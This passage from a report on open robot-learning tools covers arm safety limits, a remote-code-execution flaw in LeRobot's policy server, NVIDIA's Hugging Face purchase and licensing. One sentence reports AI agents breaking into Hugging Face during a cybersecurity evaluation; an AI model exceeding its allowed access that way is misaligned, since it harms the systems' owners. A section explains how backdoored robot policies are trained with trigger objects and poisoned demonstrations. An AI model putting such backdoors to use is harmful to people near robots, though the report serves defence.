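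The researchers would compare the total cost of the first task with that of the third, because set-up matters much less by the third. They should also train ACT on each person's demonstrations, because it is the cheapest alternative. At a minute per attempt, one round of final tests for the 30 people would take 150 hours and cost about $6,000 in wages, which either company could easily afford.

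## What safety and security risks come with shared robot models?

The most serious documented risk is a software flaw in LeRobot versions up to 0.5.1 that lets an attacker who can reach the policy server over a network run commands on its computer. A malicious shared policy is harder to spot, because someone can train it to behave normally until a particular object appears. Even a policy with no malicious training needs supervision, because it runs with fewer built-in limits than a person steering the same arm with a VR controller.

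### Limits on the arm's movement

In the Isaac Teleop example, the clutch button also serves as a dead-man switch, which stops the machine when the person lets go. While the button is released, the software keeps sending the arm its own measured joint positions, so the arm stays where it is. The motors remain powered, so users still need a way to cut the power, though doing so will probably make an arm like the SO-101 drop.

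According to Hugging Face, the arm also moves once without anyone holding the button, because the program starts by moving every joint to a reset position unless the user turns this off. Anyone setting up objects on the table should finish before starting the program. If the user chooses a leader arm instead of a VR controller, there is no clutch.

The workspace limits apply to the gripper but not the elbow. On an SO-101, the horizontal limits are beyond the arm's reach, so the software mainly keeps the gripper from pushing into the table. It doesn't detect people, and a hand resting on the table is inside the space where the gripper is allowed to move.

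A trained policy has fewer protections. The table compares the VR example with the options Hugging Face documents for `lerobot-rollout`, the command that runs a policy. A robot's own settings may add other limits.

| Protection | VR controller | Trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Moves only while a person holds a button | Yes, after the reset | No |
| Keeps the gripper above the table | Yes | Not listed |
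| Limits movement per frame | Yes, to 10 cm | Not listed |
| Lets a person pause the arm | Yes, by releasing the button | Space bar, in DAgger mode |
| Stops after a set time | Not listed | Only if the user sets `--duration` |

By default, then, a policy runs until somebody stops it. In Arkhangelskiy's tests with a Franka arm, the operator had to stop GR00T N1.6 for safety in 4.2% of runs. If every run carries the same risk, the chance of at least one such stop in 20 runs is

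1 − 0.958²⁰ ≈ 58%

An SO-101 is much weaker than a Franka, but a user who leaves the room still has no one to make those stops.

A policy can also be slow to react to a person, because the arm may finish a chunk of actions before it responds to a new camera image. nvkartik's chunks last about half a second, but when the policy runs on another computer, the default chunk is 50 actions, or about 1.7 seconds at 30 frames per second. If the connection fails just after a chunk arrives, the robot may keep moving for up to that long.

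Users who know Python can add a step that checks each command before it reaches the motors. For an SO-101 policy, this step would have to calculate the gripper's position from the joint angles and apply limits like those in the VR example. It's easier to set a short run time, clear the table and keep the power switch within reach.

### The flaw in the policy server

The policy server lets a robot with a weak computer use a policy that runs on a stronger computer. In Hugging Face's *Asynchronous Inference*, the robot client sends camera images and other observations to the server, which returns action chunks.

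The affected versions exchange this data using pickle, a Python format that can also contain instructions, which Python runs when it loads the data. VulnCheck's *LeRobot Unsafe Deserialization Remote Code Execution via gRPC* explains that the server loads what it receives without checking who sent it, so an attacker can send commands disguised as robot data. The client has the same weakness, so a malicious server could take over the robot's computer. The connection isn't encrypted, so anyone who intercepts the traffic could see the robot's camera images.

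VulnCheck, a security company, rates the flaw 9.3 out of 10, or critical. OSV's entry for the flaw, *CVE-2026-25874* (2026), lists LeRobot versions 0.3.2 to 0.5.1 as affected. An attacker could steal passwords and model files, reach other machines on the network, or interfere with the robot.

Hugging Face knew about the problem for months. The Hacker News (2026) reports that a researcher using the name chenpinji described it in December 2025, and that VulnCheck's Valentin Lobstein found it independently. In January, LeRobot's technical lead, Steven Palma, acknowledged the risk and said this part of the code needed an almost complete rewrite. He explained that security had not been a strong focus because LeRobot was mainly "a research and prototyping tool". That reasonably described how many people used it, but labs also keep valuable data on their networks.

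The flaw was public by February 27, according to MITRE's *LeRobot Unsafe Deserialization Remote Code Execution via gRPC* (2026), and Hugging Face still had not fixed it in late April. By then, the US cybersecurity agency CISA had noted that a working demonstration existed and that attackers could automate the attack.

Hugging Face planned a fix for version 0.6.0, but its release post doesn't mention one. OSV's entry, last changed nine days after the release, still lists 0.5.1 as the last affected version, which is consistent with a fix in 0.6.0 but doesn't confirm it. Users who stay on 0.5.1 because they need GR00T N1.5 are running a version known to be vulnerable.

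This attack can affect only people who use the policy server or the robot client. In Hugging Face's example, the server accepts connections only from its own computer. The danger arises when a user changes the server's address so that a robot elsewhere can connect. Hugging Face describes this use over a network, but its instructions don't mention passwords or encryption. A safer method is to keep the original address and connect through an encrypted tunnel, such as SSH, which also requires a login.

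NVIDIA's separate GR00T code has had similar problems. Zero Day Initiative's *NVIDIA Isaac-GR00T TorchSerializer Deserialization of Untrusted Data Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2025) describes a flaw that let an attacker take full control of the computer. GCVE's *CVE-2025-23296* (2025) lists the code for GR00T N1 as affected. NVIDIA issued an update, and Zero Day Initiative published the details on August 20, 2025. The next day, the researcher who had reported the first flaw reported another in the same component, affecting GR00T N1.5, which suggests the update had not fully fixed the problem.

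NVIDIA has also issued an update for the second flaw. Zero Day Initiative rates it 9.8, assuming an attacker can use it over a network without logging in. NVIDIA rates it 7.8 in *CVE-2025-33183* (2025), assuming the attacker already has some access to the computer. The more accurate rating depends on the set-up, and a lab that lets other machines connect to its GR00T server should use the higher one. Neither flaw's entry lists GR00T 1.7, but anyone still running NVIDIA's older code should install the updates.

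### Code that arrives with a download

LeRobot saves trained policies in Safetensors, a format Hugging Face created as an alternative to pickle. The Linux Foundation's *PyTorch Foundation Announces Safetensors as Newest Contributed Project* explains that the format prevents a shared model file from running hidden code. Lobstein found it ironic that Hugging Face had still used pickle to receive data from a network and had told an automatic security checker to ignore the warning.

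Other downloads can still run code. LeRobot imports any installed package whose name starts with `lerobot_robot_`, `lerobot_teleoperator_` or `lerobot_camera_`, so that someone with an unusual robot can install a plugin and use it immediately. But importing a Python package runs its code, so a malicious plugin could read the user's files or send commands to the motors. PyPI, the site that distributes most Python packages, warns that it doesn't audit them.

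The simulated scenes that people share on the Hub are programs too. A user can reduce the risk by running unfamiliar scenes and plugins on a computer or in an isolated environment with no stored passwords and no robot attached. This takes some time to set up, and a plugin that controls a real arm must eventually be connected to it.

### Policies with hidden triggers

A Safetensors file can be free of hidden code and still contain a harmful policy, because the model's weights determine the robot's behaviour. A policy has a backdoor if somebody trained it to do a task normally, such as putting a cup on a shelf, but to do something different when it encounters a trigger, like an unusual object on the table.

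Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack*, built such backdoors into four VLAs, including pi0 and pi0.5, which are both in LeRobot. They poisoned only 1% of the training data, pairing a trigger with movements the attacker wanted. The trigger was a 3D object whose appearance, size and position they had optimised. In the simulated LIBERO-Spatial tasks, one of the four, OpenVLA-OFT, carried out the attacker's movement in 86.4% of attempts with the trigger. It still succeeded at 95.2% of its normal tasks, so anyone who tested it without the trigger would see a good policy.

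In a dataset of 400 episodes, 1% is four episodes. The researchers also changed the training, teaching the normal and hijacked behaviour separately before merging them into one policy, so their result doesn't show that slipping four bad episodes into a shared dataset is enough to take over the resulting robot. Somebody who publishes a finished policy on the Hub could carry out this attack, but a person who only contributes demonstrations could not, because someone else runs the training.

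*AttackVLA* (2025) describes an attack that relies more on the training data. The attacker alters a small share of the demonstrations for each task, adding a trigger to both the images and the written instruction and replacing the recorded actions with a long sequence of the attacker's choosing. Ordinary training on the mixed data then creates the backdoor. This threat is more relevant to people who combine datasets from many contributors. Robocurve, for instance, trained its version of GR00T on 2,130 episodes from SO-101 owners, so poisoning 1% of them would mean altering about 21. Nothing suggests that any of these episodes were poisoned.

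*When Backdoors Can Be Switched Off* (2026) cites at least four earlier backdoor attacks on vision-language-action (VLA) models, one of which exploits action chunking.

Huang, Chen and colleagues did not test GR00T, but it may be vulnerable, since it also learns to copy the actions in its training data. The attack may be less reliable on a real robot than in LIBERO, for the same reasons that ordinary policies do worse outside the simulator. An attacker would also have to get the trigger into the camera's view.

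Someone who only wants to make a robot fail may not need a backdoor, since nudging a camera or asking for an object that isn't there can be enough.

### Checking data before training

Watching the recordings is a practical defence for a small dataset. At $40 an hour, watching the 41 minutes in super_chatton once would cost about $27. If Robocurve's 2,130 episodes have the same average length as super_chatton's, watching them would take nearly 15 hours and cost about $590, and a tired viewer could easily miss 21 of them.

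An attacker might alter only the recorded commands and leave the video unchanged, so checking the video alone isn't enough. LeRobot also stores the measured joint positions, which should follow the commands closely. A short program could flag episodes where the recorded command was to move left but the arm moved right. A careful attacker could change both the commands and the positions, but they would then disagree with the video.

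Users can instead avoid strangers' demonstrations and post-trained policies by making their own. Recording 100 demonstrations on an SO-101 and post-training GR00T on them costs about $88, by the earlier estimate. Users still have to trust NVIDIA's original model, but not an unknown person who adapted it. This seems worth the money for a robot that will work near people.

### What recordings reveal

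A robot's camera records the surroundings as well as the object the robot is handling. In a home, the video may show faces, children, medicines, letters or a computer screen. In a workplace, it may show staff badges, unreleased products or how quickly a particular person works. If the user also records depth, anyone with the dataset can estimate the size of the room and the distances between objects. Even the joint positions could reveal the steps of a confidential process in a factory.

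The recording mode determines how much of this data is uploaded. With `lerobot-rollout`, the basic mode saves nothing. Sentry mode records continuously and, by default, uploads to the Hub after every five episodes. Hugging Face's example runs for an hour, which produces 108,000 images from one camera at 30 frames per second. Anyone who walks past the robot during that hour will be in the dataset unless the user removes the episode. In highlight mode, the user presses a key to save an event, but LeRobot also keeps the previous 30 seconds, when people nearby may have thought nobody was recording.

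The upload options include a repository name and a task description, but no confirmation that the people in view have agreed. Users therefore have to get consent themselves, and in a workplace they need it from colleagues as well as the employer. Pointing the camera at the table and covering screens is easier than blurring thousands of frames later.

Anyone recording at home should check that the repository is private before the first upload, or turn off uploading with `--dataset.push_to_hub=false`. A private repository still depends on Hugging Face's security. In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into the company during a cybersecurity evaluation, as the evaluation group METR reported in August. Deleting a public dataset from the Hub doesn't delete copies that others have already downloaded.

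## How far do the tools depend on NVIDIA?

LeRobot depends very little on NVIDIA. A user can record demonstrations, train a small policy and run it on a robot without any NVIDIA software or chips. The tools NVIDIA added in July depend on the company much more. Businesses can use GR00T 1.7 in products, but NVIDIA supports it only on its own chips. Isaac Teleop needs an NVIDIA graphics processor, and it also needs closed NVIDIA software to read a headset. NVIDIA may also own LeRobot's developer, Hugging Face, by mid-2027.

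### What "open" means for each tool

When a company calls a tool "open", it may mean that users can read and change the code, download a model's weights (its parameters), see its training data, or run the tool on another company's chips. Most of NVIDIA's robot tools are open in some of these ways but not all.

| Tool | Code | Weights | Training data | Other companies' chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
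| LeRobot | Open (Apache 2.0) | Vary by policy | Varies by policy | Yes |
| GR00T 1.7 | Open (Apache 2.0) | Free to download, probably under NVIDIA's own licence | Described, but not fully listed | No official support |
| Isaac Teleop | Open | – | – | No |
| CloudXR | Closed | – | – | No, though it works with other companies' headsets |
| Isaac Sim | Mostly open, but needs closed NVIDIA components | – | – | No |
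| Cosmos 3 | Open | Free to download | Partly public | Possible in principle, through Diffusers |

Apache 2.0 is a common licence that lets people use, change and sell software if they keep its notices and mark the files they changed.

Training data is the least open part of GR00T 1.7. NVIDIA reports 13 datasets with 21.6 million data points in the model card for the early version but doesn't name them. It names three sources of simulated data on its developer site, including RoboCasa. Without a full list, outside researchers can't rebuild the model or check whether a test task also appeared in its training.

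Few labs could afford to rebuild it anyway. The card's energy estimate assumes 256 of NVIDIA's GB200 processors running for 120 hours, or 30,720 processor-hours. At $3.53 an hour, the October price of the older H100, a single run with no mistakes would cost about $108,000.

### Putting the cup on the shelf without NVIDIA

Someone with an SO-101 and a Mac can do the whole cup task in LeRobot. They record the demonstrations as usual and train ACT with `--policy.device=mps`, which selects Apple's graphics processor. This works because LeRobot uses PyTorch, an open-source machine-learning library that supports Apple's graphics processors and also has a version for AMD's. Large policies are less certain to work well on these chips, since developers often write the fastest parts of a model only for CUDA, NVIDIA's programming platform.

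Simulation doesn't require NVIDIA either. LIBERO and RoboCasa365, two of the benchmarks in LeRobot, use MuJoCo, an open-source physics engine from Google DeepMind. Without NVIDIA's software, the user mainly loses the scenes built for Isaac Sim and the headset control in Isaac Teleop.

GR00T 1.7 depends more on NVIDIA's hardware. NVIDIA supports it only on five families of its own chips, and its model card gives speeds only for nine NVIDIA devices. CodeForGeek's *NVIDIA Isaac GR00T N1.7 and Newton 1.4 Explained* summarises the official requirements as 16 GB of graphics memory to run the model, at least 40 GB to post-train it, and CUDA 12.8. Many home computers have 8 GB of graphics memory, which is too little unless the user compresses the weights to four bits each, according to the model card *rskill gr00t n17 libero*.

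A developer could still try running the model on another company's chip. NVIDIA lets users export the whole model to ONNX, an open format that software for other chips can read. The model might need changes to run well there, and developers can't tell from NVIDIA's published timings how fast it would be.

PyTorch's own compiler provides much of the speedup of NVIDIA's TensorRT software, and it also works on some other companies' chips. On an H100, each prediction takes 85.8 milliseconds in ordinary PyTorch, 48.6 with the compiler and 27.9 with TensorRT. The difference of about 21 milliseconds between the compiler and TensorRT hardly matters for a robot moving a cup.

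Users who rent a processor from Hugging Face will probably get an NVIDIA one. The A100, H200 and L40S on its price list are all NVIDIA products, and Fortune (2026) reported that Hugging Face also runs its paid hosting on NVIDIA processors.

### Competitors that use NVIDIA's software

On October 8, 2026, Amazon's cloud company AWS released the Physical AI Toolchain, a free set of tools for collecting robot data, training and testing models, and installing them on robots. Much of it consists of NVIDIA's tools. According to Le Fil Robotique's *AWS lance une boîte à outils open source d'IA physique* (2026), AWS provides the cloud services that train models and send them to robots, while NVIDIA provides Isaac Sim, Isaac Lab, GR00T and Cosmos.

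The toolchain works with humanoids, arms and mobile robots, which is why Le Fil Robotique calls it hardware-neutral, but anyone who uses the Isaac Sim part needs an NVIDIA processor. AWS gave no performance figures and named no customer using the full toolchain in production.

The physics engine Newton is a partial exception to NVIDIA's control. NVIDIA started it with Disney Research and Google DeepMind, and it is now a Linux Foundation project under Apache 2.0, so NVIDIA can't close it on its own. But Newton builds on Warp, an NVIDIA library that runs at full speed only on NVIDIA's chips, so users may still depend on the company's hardware.

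For someone who wants to avoid NVIDIA, LeRobot with a leader arm and MuJoCo is a more practical alternative than AWS's toolchain.

### Which licence covers GR00T 1.7?

GR00T N1.7's code is under Apache 2.0, and its weights are most likely under the NVIDIA Open Model License. NVIDIA has described the terms inconsistently. In the notes that accompany the code, it calls GR00T N1.7 "fully commercially licensable under Apache 2.0", and its developer site also lists the model under Apache 2.0, but the model card for the early version names the NVIDIA Open Model License. In *License not Apache 2.0 ?*, Hub user hrayo712 asked NVIDIA to explain the conflict.

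Models derived from GR00T 1.7 have different licenses, so they don't settle the question. On July 1, NVIDIA released one that moves an apple to a plate, and *GR00T N1.7 ApplePnP V1* (2026) puts it under the "NVIDIA Open Model Agreement". Another developer, deformable-bench, chose Apache 2.0 for a version that flattens T-shirts, but notes in *GR00T N1.7 — flatten_tshirt* that NVIDIA's terms cover the Cosmos part.

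The best evidence for separate licences comes from NVIDIA's related project for whole-body humanoid control, whose *License* puts the code under Apache 2.0 and the weights under the NVIDIA Open Model License. NVIDIA may have meant to do the same with GR00T 1.7 and used "Apache 2.0" loosely for both parts. It could also have changed the licence after the early release, so companies should check the licence file that comes with the weights they download.

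Both licences allow commercial use, which limits the practical difference between them. Under the NVIDIA licence, anyone who distributes a model must credit NVIDIA and follow its Trustworthy AI terms. This hardly affects a person who trains GR00T for their own robot arm. A company that ships robots with GR00T installed should include the credit, keep the Apache notices for the code and have a lawyer read NVIDIA's terms.

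Access can be a more immediate obstacle. GR00T 1.7 contains Cosmos-Reason2-2B, and users need approved access to that model on the Hub, according to CodeForGeek. Some programs download it again each time they load GR00T, so a robot could fail to start if its computer is offline or lacks an approved account. Anyone deploying GR00T should save a local copy of all its parts and test it with the network disconnected.

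### Was it the first commercial model?

NVIDIA's claim that GR00T 1.7 is "the first open and commercially viable robot foundation model" is wrong if it covers all robots. Companies could use two other robot foundation models before GR00T 1.7 existed. Physical Intelligence released pi0 in February 2025 with its code under Apache 2.0, and the weights build on a Google model whose terms also allow commercial use. Hugging Face released SmolVLA under Apache 2.0 in June 2025.

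The claim is true within NVIDIA's own series. NVIDIA's *GR00T N1.5 3B* describes that model as "ready for non-commercial use", and *rskill gr00t n17 libero* reports that GR00T N1 and N1.6 also had non-commercial licences. In August 2025, a developer who wanted to use GR00T in industrial robots asked NVIDIA about the licence in *Clarification on GR00T License for Commercial Use*. The code was under Apache 2.0 but was of little use to a business without the weights.

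NVIDIA's forum post on GR00T 1.7, *EARLY ACCESS*, presented the new licence as a major change, and for LeRobot users it was. From October 2025 until July 2026, the only GR00T model in the library was N1.5, which companies could experiment with but not put in a product. Version 0.6.0 removed that limit, which may matter more to a business than any difference in performance between the two models.

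### The purchase of Hugging Face

On September 3, 2026, NVIDIA agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion. In *Nvidia confirms it is buying Hugging Face for $12.93bn*, Stanciuc (2026) calculates that this is about 86 times Hugging Face's yearly revenue of $150 million. Stanciuc also notes that investors valued the company at $4.5 billion in 2023, about a third of the purchase price.

At that price, NVIDIA is clearly paying for more than Hugging Face's current income. People who download open models usually run them on computers with NVIDIA chips. Jensen Huang, NVIDIA's chief executive, told CNBC that about half of its business comes from cloud providers and that open models largely drive the rest. *NVIDIA plans to acquire Hugging Face and keep AI development platform open* (Demaitre, 2026) also links NVIDIA's support for open software to demand for its chips.

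Huang promised that Hugging Face would stay open to models from every developer and keep supporting other companies' chips and clouds. He wrote that "NVIDIA compute will not be required to build on or deploy through Hugging Face." DW reported that Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, told CNBC the team would run an "independently neutral platform" inside NVIDIA.

These promises leave NVIDIA a lot of room to favor its own products. Hugging Face could keep its promise to support AMD chips and still take months to fix a bug that affects them. It could host every rival of GR00T and still use GR00T in each beginner's guide. The promises are also public statements by executives, who can change their minds or leave. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal* (2026) reports that Huang left the chief executive's post on November 12 and returned on December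 1.

Reuters reported on October 28 that the US Justice Department was looking into whether buying Hugging Face would let NVIDIA "capture a fundamental distribution point for AI" and use the company to hurt rivals. Reuters relied on two unnamed people, and the department declined to comment (Stan, 2026, *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports*). The department has also spent years investigating NVIDIA's other deals and how it sells chips.

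The government's inquiry could end with officials approving the purchase, going to court to block it, or asking for conditions, which might make some of Huang's promises binding. On December 4, EconoTimes reported that the companies still expected to close the deal in the first half of 2027. Hugging Face's shareholders would receive about $11.9 billion, and up to $1 billion would go towards keeping employees.

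### What happens to LeRobot and the robots?

Neither company appears to have published a plan for LeRobot under NVIDIA. Huang didn't mention LeRobot or Hugging Face's robots in his announcement. Hugging Face's founders expect to stay, according to Demaitre. One of them, Thomas Wolf, has helped lead the robotics work. In Sequoia Capital's *Building the “App Store” for Robots*, Wolf said the aim was to give people "basic building blocks" to create things with, but he didn't discuss what would change under NVIDIA.

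NVIDIA would also get what The Information's *Hugging Face Is Making A Big Robotics Push* calls a "budding robot business". Hugging Face bought Pollen Robotics, the maker of Reachy 2, in 2025. A week before the purchase agreement, Pollen introduced Microduck, a $399 robot duck for developers to teach tricks through reinforcement learning (Fried, 2026, *Hugging Face debuts Microduck, an adorable $399 waddling robot*). It can walk, roller-skate and lift about 100 grams, and Pollen planned to ship it by Christmas (Popa, 2026, *Hugging Face's Microduck is a $399 robot that roller skates*).

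Microduck's software is open source, but its hardware design is not (*Pollen Robotics, filiale d'Hugging Face, ouvre les précommandes de son Microduck*). Hugging Face announced when it bought Pollen that it would sell open-source robots, so it had already moved away from fully open hardware on one product before NVIDIA agreed to buy Hugging Face. If its next robot also has closed hardware, that alone won't show that NVIDIA caused the change.

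The purchase could put NVIDIA in an awkward position with other robot makers, because it sells them chips and gives them software but would now also own a company that sells robots. A cheaper Reachy with NVIDIA's full support might worry a maker of industrial humanoids, though a $399 robot duck is unlikely to.

### What NVIDIA's money could fix

LeRobot would benefit from more engineers. Hugging Face left the policy server's flaw unfixed for months, and Isaac Teleop was still only an example in August. Nick Patience of the research firm Futurum told CIO Dive that the purchase could bring Hugging Face more security staff and money, greater reliability and better tools for evaluating models.

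The analyst Zeus Kerravala makes a similar case in SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia’s Hugging Face deal is a bet on open models* (2026). Hugging Face stores more than 3 million models and checks files for security problems on yearly revenue of about $150 million. Kerravala considers it underfunded for such an important service. A company in that position could easily cut a free robotics library, while NVIDIA can afford to maintain it for years.

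More money won't necessarily make LeRobot safer, though. NVIDIA is far richer than Hugging Face, and its own GR00T code had similar security flaws.

### Would NVIDIA favour its own products?

Axios' *Nvidia aims to broaden its AI dominance with Hugging Face deal* (2026) describes the purchase as part of an effort to increase NVIDIA's control over the software behind AI. NVIDIA could do this in LeRobot without removing anything, because most beginners copy the first command in a guide. If that command trains GR00T on a rented NVIDIA processor, many will never find out that ACT might work on the laptop they already own.

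NVIDIA would also learn more about its competitors. Ynetnews' *Nvidia's next AI play* notes that the platform's owner can see more closely which technologies developers are adopting. For example, NVIDIA could see SO-101 owners switching to a new policy before the policy's developers did, and adjust GR00T in response.

Delangue responds to such worries by saying that "everyone can fork our open source if they're not happy about it." Forking a program means copying its code and developing the copy separately. Kerravala calls the threat of a fork stronger than any promise, because NVIDIA paid for developers' trust and would lose it by favouring its own products.

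The threat of a fork is credible for the LeRobot library, whose licence allows anyone to copy it. It is weaker for the Hub, because a fork wouldn't include the Hub's storage, user accounts or the thousands of robot datasets people have shared there. Somebody would have to copy the public datasets, pay to host them and persuade their contributors to move. A gradual shift toward NVIDIA might never annoy enough people to make that worthwhile.

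NVIDIA earns money when people train any policy on its chips, so it has little reason to hold back pi0.5 or SmolVLA. It has a much stronger reason to let support for AMD and Apple chips fall behind, so any favoritism toward NVIDIA is most likely to appear there. Justin Boitano, an NVIDIA vice-president, argues that a model's weights are just numbers, which open programs such as vLLM can run on many companies' chips. But those programs mainly serve language models, and robot policies like GR00T need other software.

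### How to tell

Kerravala suggests watching for a year whether rival chips keep equal treatment in documentation and whether Hugging Face's staff still set the Hub's rules. LeRobot's code and most of its discussions are public, so researchers could make more specific measurements:

| What to measure | Sign of a tilt after the purchase |
|---|---|
| Policy in the beginner guides | GR00T replaces ACT, even for short tasks on cheap arms |
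| Time to add another company's policy | Rivals wait longer than they did before |
| Time to fix bugs on Apple and AMD chips | It grows, while fixes for NVIDIA chips stay fast |
| Search results and recommendations on the Hub | NVIDIA's models rise without a matching rise in use |
| Processors for rented training jobs | Hugging Face turns down cheaper chips from other makers |
| Changes to the dataset format | New features work only with NVIDIA's tools |

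NVIDIA pays its own engineers to add GR00T to LeRobot, so new versions of GR00T may arrive quickly even if Hugging Face treats everyone equally. Researchers therefore need to check whether competitors wait longer than they did for earlier releases, which would be better evidence of favoritism. Those waits could also grow because Hugging Face is receiving more submissions, so researchers should check whether NVIDIA's submissions wait longer too.

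Researchers should start collecting this data before the deal closes. Bug reports and code changes will probably stay public, but search rankings and recommendations are hard to reconstruct later. They could save the first page of Hub results for "robot policy" every week, along with each model's downloads and likes.

Individual users can protect themselves more simply, by keeping their own copies of their datasets and occasionally training ACT on them using a computer without an NVIDIA chip. If the training stops working after a LeRobot update, they can go back to the previous version and report the problem.
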